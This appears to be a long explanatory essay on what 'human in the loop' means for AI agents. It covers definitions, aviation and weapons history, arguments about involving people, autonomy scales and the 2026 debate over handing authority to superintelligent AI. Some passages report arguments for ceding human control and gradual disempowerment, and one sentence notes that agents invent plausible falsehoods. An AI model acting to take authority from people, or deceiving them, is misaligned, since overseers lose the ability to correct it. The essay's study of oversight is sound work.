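# Keeping people involved as AI becomes more autonomous

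## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, usually over many steps. It can search files, run programs, send messages or edit a website, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Agents increasingly carry out long tasks with little human input, and arrangements that keep a person involved are usually called "human in the loop". The phrase is decades older than AI agents, and people use it for several arrangements that have little in common.

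Suppose a hotel company asks an agent to change its booking software so that guests can move a reservation to new dates without cancelling it. A person could be involved at several points. Someone has to set the goal, including details such as whether a moved reservation keeps its old price. An engineer might review the agent's plan and insist that it leave the payment page until last. The front-desk manager might explain that wedding parties sign a contract that forbids moving individual rooms, which the agent couldn't learn from the code. Before the agent changes the live database, it might send an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow one action. At the end, someone can try the new page and decide whether to keep it.

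How many of these points involve a person is a separate question from how capable the agent is. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what its owners let it do alone. Autonomy is how far designers design or allow it to operate without a person's involvement, and they often grade it in levels. The hotel's agent may be able to update the live site at three in the morning, but the company may still forbid it.

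With a human in the loop, the work includes steps that a person must take, such as giving information, deciding or approving. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. For example, an agent might message an engineer about a database change while she is at lunch. A request for approval and a notice that allows ten minutes for objections could look almost identical on her screen, but the agent waits for her reply in the first case and goes ahead without it in the second.

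Neither term specifies what the person contributes. Participation is contributing to the goals, plan or content of the work, as distinct from checking it. Oversight is monitoring an AI system and being able to correct, stop or overrule it. The front-desk manager who explains the wedding contract participates, because what she knows changes the software. But she doesn't oversee the agent, since she may never see the code and has no way to stop the agent. An engineer on the night shift who watches the agent's changes on a dashboard, ready to undo any that break the site, oversees the agent without having had any say in what it is building or why.

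A person can be in the loop and still provide very little oversight. Someone who must click "approve" before every action, but clicks without looking, is a necessary step in the process. Baum and Laux argue that this person is still not an overseer, because oversight takes preparation and a real ability to intervene.

People seem to feel these differences when asked. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgements about how much work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. Their answers reflected trust and money, but also how much they valued doing the activity themselves. An approval prompt protects a person's authority, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to take part in the activity.

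### Where the phrase comes from

In control engineering, where the term originated, a loop is a cycle in which a controller measures what a machine is doing, adjusts it, and measures again. A thermostat completes this cycle without human help, while a pilot flying by hand is part of it, reading the instruments and moving the controls. *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications* (Pedelty, 1965), a report to NASA, divided control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems "containing a human in the loop" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

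The phrase has since picked up at least three meanings, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation, the person in the loop is an operator who prevents harm. As autopilots and warning devices took over more of the flying during the twentieth century, the crew's job shifted towards catching what the machines missed. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, credits ground-proximity warnings with a sharp fall, from 1975 on, in crashes where a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. But he also describes accidents at Detroit and Dallas in which the crews apparently skipped a check of the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and the device that should have warned them failed. Engineers had installed such devices as a backup, but after years of reliable service,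 crews had come to treat some of them as the first line of defence. Billings concluded that designers needed a philosophy of automation centred on the human operator.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) recommends "co-pilot" as a metaphor for AI because the pilot remains responsible, makes the critical decisions, and assigns or withdraws the co-pilot's duties. US aviation rules hold the pilot in command, even a remote one, legally responsible for the flight regardless of how much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett made this point in a talk on the gap between authority and responsibility, reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*.

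With weapons, the person in the loop is someone who authorises force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, set out definitions that later writers still cite. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. *Losing Humanity* also counts an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop if the operator's supervision is limited enough. Military usage has since moved. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes a general who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide fast enough. Nuclear policy still uses the older standard. A 2024 White House framework forbids agencies to use AI in a way that removes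 the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

In machine learning, the person in the loop is a source of data and has almost no control over the system. In active learning, for example, the system picks the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them, so that the system learns more from fewer labels. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, complain that this assumes people like to work as efficient labelling machines.

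Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known descendant of this work, and it shaped most of the chatbots and agents now in use. People compare several answers that a model has given to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how well people would like it. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), calls the scoring of answers by people at OpenAI a key way its models improve. The people who do this influence how a model generally behaves, but they do so during training, and none of them is there when the hotel's agent rewrites a booking page. Their share of the training may also be shrinking. According to *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement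 of aims by the AI company Thinking Machines, each laboratory now uses its previous flagship model to generate training data and a reward signal for the next.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that an AI agent brings all three meanings together in one person. When the hotel's engineer clicks "approve", she is supposed to be preventing harm, she is authorising an action, and her click may later serve as training data. Experiments can test whether her attention and skill hold up under these combined demands.

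### Who is helping whom

"In the loop" is also ambiguous about who makes the decisions. Natarajan and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a video service recommends clips, and a person sometimes corrects it when it shows something inappropriate. The service takes the correction into account and continues to decide what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI system points out that the patient has diabetes and suggests that the physician reconsider. She may change the prescription if she didn't know about the diabetes, or keep it if she judges that relieving acute pain matters more. In both cases, a person and a machine exchange information, and the machine updates its suggestions. But the video service makes the decisions in the first case, with some human help, whereas the physician makes them in the second and could treat the patient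 without the AI.

They propose keeping the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems like the video service and calling the physician's arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". One arrangement is often part of the other. For example, checking a prescription for dangerous drug interactions is a well-defined problem that a machine can mostly handle, with a person correcting it. That check is part of the much less well-defined problem of diagnosis, where they would leave the physician in charge.

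The phrase "human in the loop" strictly requires only that a human exchange information with an AI, so it covers very different arrangements. According to Axios, technology executives have used it for at least three: an AI that assists people, an AI that hands over at key moments (OpenAI's Operator agent let the user take over to type in payment details), and people who review finished work. Researchers' usage also varies. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to people giving input that improves a model, and uses "algorithm-in-the-loop" where a person makes the final decision. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), "human-in-the-loop" means that the AI does most of the work and a researcher then validates every data point.

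Proposals to clarify what "human in the loop" means conflict with each other. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a judge who consults a computer's risk score before sentencing is a human in the loop, because only the judge can issue the sentence. By Natarajan and colleagues' reasoning, the same case is AI in the loop. Their example of a human in the loop is a video service that runs on its own unless somebody corrects it, which Baum and Laux's definitions would class as human on the loop. The term can therefore refer to the arrangement where the person has the most control or to one where the person has the least.

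This matters for testing. A hospital that buys the physician's assistant as though it were a video recommender will probably judge it by accuracy. But even a very accurate assistant can leave patients no better off, because the result depends on what physicians do with its advice. This also matters legally. European data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many lawyers read as requiring a person in the decision chain. The EU's AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves everything.

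A company can also truthfully claim to have a human in the loop after that person has gone from making the decisions to handling the exceptions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes how agents tend to move from the first arrangement to the second. At first, the hotel's engineer writes the code and the AI makes suggestions. Later, the agent writes the code and contacts her only when an action is risky, when the agent is uncertain, or when company policy requires it.

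DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to stop using the phrase "in the loop", because whether it applies depends on how one defines the process. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next vehicle, though nothing about the car or the driver has changed. He would rather ask whether there is meaningful human control, a standard concerned with the quality of the person's role. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundary, and they propose naming the decision each time. For example, an engineer might be in the loop for changes to the database and on the loop for changes to the page layout. That seems enough to make the phrase usable as a description. It does not answer DiNapoli's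 other complaint, that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does, and Baum and Laux do not claim that it should.

### Participation as a design goal

DiNapoli cites legal scholars who call the usual way of involving people "slap a human in it". A team builds an agent to finish tasks alone, measures how often it succeeds, and then adds an approval prompt when somebody worries about the risks, so the person gets whatever role is left over.

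Treating participation as a design goal, like speed or accuracy, means specifying how much of it the system should provide, building the system to provide it, and testing whether it does. For the hotel, the specification might be that the front-desk manager settles the rules for group bookings before the agent writes any code that depends on them. Cheng and Cheng, who call human involvement a "controllable variable", give a template for such specifications. It records when a person comes in, who it is, what they do (approve, correct, add context or merely watch), and through which channel. Cheng and Cheng focus mostly on approvals and escalation, and they expect to reduce intervention as agents prove reliable, so although the template makes the choice visible, a company could fill it in carefully and end up with hardly any participation.

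Building for participation takes more than adding a step. The manager cannot contribute her knowledge of wedding contracts if the agent shows her only a list of altered files. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, which announces a model for live conversation by voice and video, argues that people often drop out of the work "because the interface has no room for them", even where they are still needed. The company has a product to sell, but it does not call for involving people everywhere. It writes elsewhere that machines should do what they can do reliably on their own. Mitchell and colleagues, who are more worried, make a similar demand about oversight. They want developers to treat what overseers need to think clearly as "first-class design constraints", on a level with the agent's capability.

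Measurement is the least developed part. Agents are often judged by the length of the software tasks they can complete by themselves, but a system can improve on that measure while becoming harder to work with. Thinking Machines built some tests of its own, including one that checks whether a model supplies the right word at the right moment each time a speaker slips into another language. Such tests measure whether a model responds in time for a person to work with it, but not whether the person's contribution made the work better or whether it was the work the person wanted. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) calls for evaluations that come closer to this by testing whether a system helps people clarify, inspect and revise their goals. In the hotel's case, such a test would have to find out whether the manager had a better idea, after an hour with the agent, of what guests should be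 able to do with their bookings.

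## Why involve people in work an AI could do alone?

Suppose the hotel's agent could do the whole job overnight, including writing the rule for group bookings. Asking the front-desk manager anything would then take extra time, and the company would want a reason to do it. Computer scientists were arguing about this choice long before such agents existed. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that took the initiative based on a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that its users could understand and control.

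People who side with Shneiderman give two kinds of reason. Some say people make the work better, because they know things the machine doesn't and catch its mistakes. Others say that someone must answer for the work, that deciding is valuable in itself, or that people who are no longer needed lose influence over institutions. The second kind of reason might hold even if the machine did the work better alone.

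### People know more than they can write down

An agent works towards what someone has asked for and whatever else it can infer. But people can't state everything they want in advance, because they discover some of it by seeing results. Much of the knowledge that would improve the work is also local or tacit, meaning people picked it up on the spot or can't easily put it into words. If so, instructions are never complete at the start, and someone with the missing knowledge needs to stay involved throughout.

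The point about local knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek's side of a debate over economic planning. He argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could gather what individuals know about their particular time and place. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The political scientist James C. Scott made a related case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), using the example of German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count. The first generation of trees grew well, but later plantings did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth that kept the soil fertile.

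Thinking Machines similarly argues that deciding what AI should do takes knowledge and judgement, and that people acquire both "through continuous contact with the work". If so, a manager who stops dealing with bookings would gradually lose the knowledge that made her input useful.

But an AI may lack this knowledge only because it lacks the data. An agent could read ten years of the hotel's email, find the wedding contracts and the complaints about them, and ask the manager about the rest in five minutes. Hayek's argument also doesn't fully support involving people, because he was arguing against central planning. A hotel chain could run a separate agent in each building and let each one learn its own circumstances. Thinking Machines partly accepts this. It complains that most AI is trained in a handful of places and then frozen, and it wants AIs "as diverse and distributed as people themselves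 are".

The best reply is that some of what the agent needs to know isn't in any record because nobody has decided it yet. For example, until a storm grounds half of a couple's guests, the hotel manager may not know whether she thinks the couple should get their deposit back, whatever the contract says. That is a good reason to involve her in choices about how the hotel treats people, but a weaker reason to ask her for facts she happens to know. If the agent learned to predict her choices too, the remaining reason to ask her would be that the decision is hers to make.

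### People catch mistakes

Agents make errors, some of them serious or irreversible, and people notice some that the agent misses. Having a person check the work should therefore reduce the harm, which is a reason for human oversight but not for participation in the work itself.

An earlier paper by Mitchell and colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), describes a false alarm in 1980. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people averted disaster by checking the warning against other systems. Shneiderman suggests that people might see what a machine can't because systems trained on past data tend to repeat past patterns. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used searches for things like tissues and flu medicine to predict outbreaks. Its predictions failed as people searched in new ways and Google revised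 its search algorithms, and the company shut it down. Today's agents can look up what has changed, so this example is weaker evidence than it once was.

A reviewer can also make things worse. Let *e* be the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and fixes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

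*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI agent's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, she removes errors from 5% of all outputs and adds them to 1.8%, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. If the agent is wrong only 1% of the time and she reviews just as well, she removes errors from 0.5% of outputs and adds them to almost 2%, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%.

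AI can also do the checking. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes AI systems finding critical vulnerabilities in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Its maintainers had presumably been looking for such flaws too.

Defenders of human review can argue that two models with similar training may fail in the same places, so a person who makes different mistakes could catch errors that a more accurate AI checker misses. Some errors also matter more than others. An engineer who spoils twenty page layouts but stops one deletion of the guest database has done more good than harm. These are good arguments for having an attentive person check the work at a few dangerous points, but they don't justify an approval prompt before every action.

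### Someone has to answer for the work

When a system harms somebody, the people behind it owe that person an explanation and a remedy. An AI system can't answer for the harm, because it has no money to pay and no position to lose. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, add that existing law doesn't hold agents accountable, which leaves it unclear whether the fault lies with the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or the algorithm. A person can fairly answer only for what she could understand and affect, so somebody must be able to understand and affect what the agent does. Shneiderman similarly argues that people must be able to anticipate what their automation will do, because "they, not the machines, are responsible". He also wants every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

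Yet the law often holds people liable for harm they had no part in. Employers can be liable for what their employees do, and manufacturers for defects that nobody noticed. The hotel company could accept liability for its agent, buy insurance and let the agent work alone. Involving a person might even make things less fair by providing someone to blame. Zou and colleagues count it as an advantage that the law can often hold the human operator responsible, but that might be unfair to an engineer who had nine seconds to look at a database change.

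Still, compensation is only part of being accountable. A couple whose rooms the agent has cancelled will want to know why and to reach someone who can change the decision. The agent could write them a fluent explanation, but someone at the hotel would still have to take responsibility for it. So the hotel needs a person who can explain and reverse what the agent does and has the time and authority to do so, though she doesn't have to approve each step in advance.

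### Deciding has value in itself

People care about taking part in decisions about their work and their society, apart from how well those decisions turn out. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, for example, participants valued doing an activity themselves. If an AI decides instead, people lose this involvement even when the result is better, so better results alone can't determine whether to involve them.

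Shneiderman compares two ways to help an older person clean up after dinner. A robot could clear the table and load the dishwasher, or someone could build a small dishwasher beside the table so that she can slide the plates in herself. Both get the dishes clean, but Shneiderman thinks that the robot erodes her agency and the tableside dishwasher supports it.

One argument for keeping people involved is political and concerns whole societies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares rule by AI with older arguments over autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He says that more efficient decisions by a centralised authority wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

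But people can hand over decisions without losing their autonomy, as a patient does when she chooses to let a surgeon pick the technique. Someone's wish to stay in charge may also harm other people, as when a bad driver who enjoys driving endangers pedestrians. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an extreme case for delegation from the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its aims fully matched theirs, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity".

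Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean once it was in charge, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. The question of consent would remain even if the AI turned out to be kind. Unlike a patient, who can find another surgeon, people who had handed over the direction of their civilisation might have no way to take it back. Perhaps they could vote for the handover anyway, and anyone who stopped them would be overriding their self-determination. But the voters would also be deciding for people not yet born, who would inherit the arrangement without a vote.

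### People who are not needed lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials; companies need workers and customers; and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes. For example, workers can strike and officials can refuse orders.

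AI could replace most of what people contribute to companies and governments, and competition would push both to let it. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, much as governments that live on oil revenue do now. People would then lose their means of pressing their interests, and institutions would have much less reason to attend to those interests. Losses in one area could spread to others, since companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on influencing the law. All this could happen without any AI seizing power. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it, and people might end up unable to reverse the result.

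Critics can point out that many people have influence without being needed for work. Pensioners vote, and shareholders own companies they don't work for. If AI systems were aligned with the people they served, each person could also have an AI advocate that warned them when their interests were at risk. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Property and voting rights depend on states continuing to enforce them, and an advocate could warn of a harmful trend but couldn't stop it if everyone who refused to join in was outcompeted.

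Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, detests what he calls the "silent consensus" in his industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball argued that someone who held this belief five or ten years ago, on hearing what AI can do today, would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will replace people quickly. It is weaker evidence against slow replacement, since a loss of influence might follow a loss of jobs by many years. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many tenets of liberalism might have to be given up.

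In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, doesn't promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, institutions will still need people.

A hotel that keeps a manager it doesn't need barely slows the trend and raises its own costs. The manager also has little leverage if she stays only because of the company's goodwill. The argument applies better to laws than to interfaces. A rule that certain decisions are invalid without a person's consent, as with a jury's verdict, makes people necessary again for as long as the rule lasts.

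### If the agent errs less than anyone available

Suppose the hotel chain compares its agent with its best staff for a year, and the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes at every task, including guessing what guests and managers will want. Most human checks would then add more errors than they removed. A few would still be worthwhile, where a mistake would be disastrous and a person might catch what the agent's automated checkers miss. The manager's local knowledge would also matter less, except on questions that nobody had settled.

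The other reasons for involving people would still apply. A couple harmed by one of the agent's rare mistakes would still want someone to answer for it, and the manager might still care about shaping her own workplace. The worry about influence would grow, because a company with a better agent needs its staff less.

However, if a person makes worse decisions than the machine, keeping her involved for these reasons makes the outcome worse on average. In a hotel that might mean an annoyed guest, but in an emergency ward it could mean a death. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Amodei and others think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents argue, for example, that people should drive much less if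 statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

The example works because almost everyone agrees on what counts as a crash. People disagree more about whether a hotel should refund a wedding deposit, so an agent's error rate can't show that it decides better than the manager. According to Mills, Amodei also expects that people will want to keep control of many decisions, including some that an AI would make better. Both positions make sense if the first concerns tasks with an agreed measure of success and the second concerns what people want to achieve.

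### The case for leaving the agent alone

Involving people slows the work and takes their time and effort. An agent that needs forty replies from an engineer has to wait until she is free to give them, and a model that could work through the night is more useful if it doesn't have to wait. Zou and colleagues, who want people involved, concede that researchers often ignore this burden. Evaluations measure the agent's accuracy but have no standard measures of the time and effort people put in. A human-agent team could therefore score better than an agent alone even if the improvement didn't justify the time people spent.

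The history of AI research also gives some support to leaving people out. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a "bitter lesson" from seventy years of that research, that general methods that scale with computing power beat methods built on human expertise by a large margin (recounted in O'Reilly, *Human-Pilled*, 2026). In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the results, with rewards based on measurable outcomes such as a person's heart rate or exam marks. They argue that if human raters judge each action in advance, an agent can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

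This is a serious objection to having people judge each of an agent's methods. It is a weaker objection to having people set the goals, which Silver and Sutton allow for. A user could say what she wants, and her feedback could adjust which results the agent pursues. They also acknowledge that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene. O'Reilly accepts the bitter lesson and still calls himself "human-pilled". He complains that AI laboratories study rogue AI and job losses, but not how to create new economic opportunities for people.

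Watching how an agent behaves is one of the main ways people could find out whether it is reliably aligned. If it is, supervising it might be a waste of effort, so it makes sense to relax oversight as evidence of alignment comes in, but not to drop it beforehand. Even if the agent is aligned, there could be other reasons to involve people. A manager, for example, might still want a say in her own workplace.

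### Who holds which view

Thinking Machines wants people involved even as models become more capable, and says interactivity "should scale alongside intelligence". Its chief executive, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the company designed its interaction models to keep people in the loop. These models can take in new information while they are thinking.

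Zou and colleagues argue that systems in which people and agents work together should come before autonomous ones, because autonomous agents invent plausible falsehoods, misread vague goals and leave nobody clearly accountable. In the systems they propose, people supply information, give feedback on the agent's work, and take control when the stakes are high. They point to uses in medicine, finance and software, and want researchers to measure progress by how well systems work with people. Much of their case depends on the weaknesses of agents "at this stage of development". Agents have improved considerably since 2025, and the argument about accountability has held up best.

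In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code without human limits, but don't object to agents with less autonomy. Shneiderman offers the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" in place of the usual "humans in the loop".

In November 2026 the debate turned to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Executives at rival companies had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,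 called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task. He opposes the first, but *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him saying that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from end to end is "clearly desirable in many cases". He would slow or stop some uses, such as AI that develops more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with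 Amodei.

Castro suggests that the executives differ less in practice than in rhetoric, which seems right because all of them sell systems that do more and more work alone, and all say that people should stay in control. Some critics doubt that they can keep doing both. Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with replacing people with machines, which nobody voted for. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

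Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, confirms that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements, but thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not building superintelligent AI. He discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use monitoring and well-aligned AIs to keep badly aligned ones below the level where they could endanger the world. The plan would require limiting how fast AI advances, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

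## How is work divided between a person and an AI agent?

Nearly everyone in the handover debate wants agents to do some things alone and people to decide others. Engineers looked for ways to describe such divisions long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles fitted with cameras and mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

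At level 1, the person does the whole job. The computer lists the options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and selects one at level 4, but the person still decides whether to carry it out. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6, it announces its next action in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job alone, and the levels differ mainly in when it reports to the person. It reports every time at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

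In the hotel example, the engineer at lunch would be at level 5 if the agent needed her approval for the database change, and at level 6 if it gave her ten minutes to object. So the boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls about halfway up the scale.

One level of automation can't describe every part of a job, though. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The hotel's agent could work at a high level of automation when searching every booking record and working out which reservations the new page would break. The engineer could then choose the fix herself and leave the agent to install it.

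It matters which part of a task a designer automates. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which people and a computer did significantly worse when they drew up the options together than when either did so alone. Sharing a step between a person and a machine is therefore not automatically a safe compromise. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what the system was doing and what was likely to happen next, but the results were only slightly better.

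### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after what the user does. It illustrates every level with the same request, which covers the period since ChatGPT's release in 2022: "Help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States".

At level 1 the user is an **operator**. She plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and offers code while she charts data, but it does nothing she hasn't requested or accepted.

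At level 2, the person is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the reports to read and does the hypotheses and data analysis herself. Both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent notifies her and she tells it to skip that article. She can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

At level 3 she is a **consultant**. The agent leads for long stretches and asks for her views, for example on which research to read more deeply. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its output or take over.

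At level 4 she is an **approver**. She lists in advance which actions need her permission. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It comes back only when it needs something like a password or a signature. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm that bullet points are fine, whereas a level 3 agent might have asked what she wanted from the report.

At level 5 she is an **observer**. The agent chooses the questions, finds the data and writes the report. She can read its log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

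A person's participation mostly disappears between levels 3 and 4. A consultant at level 3 still contributes to the content of the report, while an approver at level 4 mostly accepts or rejects what the agent has chosen.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separable from its capability. They support this by keeping the agent's model, tools and computer the same at every level of autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

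An agent's design and its capability are harder to separate in a test. Feng and colleagues suggest first running an agent without any help, then adding increasing user involvement until it passes a chosen score. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But an agent could fail the first round because its developers designed it to wait for an answer or because it wasn't capable of finishing, and it could get the same level in either case.

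Other scales measure other things, so "level 3" means little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the levels used for self-driving cars. At their level 3, a system performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, and at their level 3 the AI is an equal collaborator. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has four levels: a system that only recommends, followed by human in, on and out of the loop.

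### Objections to having levels at all

Some researchers think the whole approach is mistaken. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, summarises their criticisms: the scales lack a scientific basis, they fix the division of work in advance, and they treat people and machines as interchangeable. People and machines aren't interchangeable, because giving a task to a machine changes what the person has to do. If an agent took over the hotel's coding, the engineer's job would change to include reading code she hadn't written and working out why the agent wrote it that way.

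David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have studied levels of automation experimentally, defend the scales on four grounds. The scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by setting out the ways to share control. They let researchers test how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. Using a scale doesn't fix the level of automation, which can change during the work. And anyone who builds an automated system has to decide how much to automate, with or without a scale.

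The last two points seem right, and they answer the complaint about fixing the division in advance. The second is shakier, because Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that the models' predictions don't match what researchers observe. None of the four points fully answers the charge of interchangeability either, since we can know that the engineer is at level 5 without knowing what her new job involves. The scales are useful for describing who may do what, but much less useful for predicting how well the work will go.

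Ben Shneiderman, who debated software agents with Pattie Maes in 1997, objects to putting automation and human control on a single scale, where more of one always means less of the other. He prefers to treat them as two dimensions, so that a system can have a lot of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. A piano gives its player a great deal of control with almost no automation, while a car's airbag is highly automated and gives the driver almost no control.

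The camera works this way because it and the photographer control different things. There is still a trade-off for any single setting, such as the exposure, because either the camera or the photographer picks it, even if she can override the camera afterwards. So the older scale still applies to single decisions, but Shneiderman's two dimensions show why it is a mistake to apply it to a whole job. For example, the hotel's agent could write all the software while the front-desk manager decided every rule about guests.

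### Counting interventions

A scale gives an agent a grade, but two agents with the same grade can need people to very different extents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, propose reporting an intervention rate as well:

R = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of mandatory human gates, which are points where the ordinary work can't continue until a person acts. One example is a required check of a laboratory procedure before the instruments run it. Watching the agent, inspecting its work afterwards, setting its initial limits and being able to stop it in an emergency don't count. N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the work.

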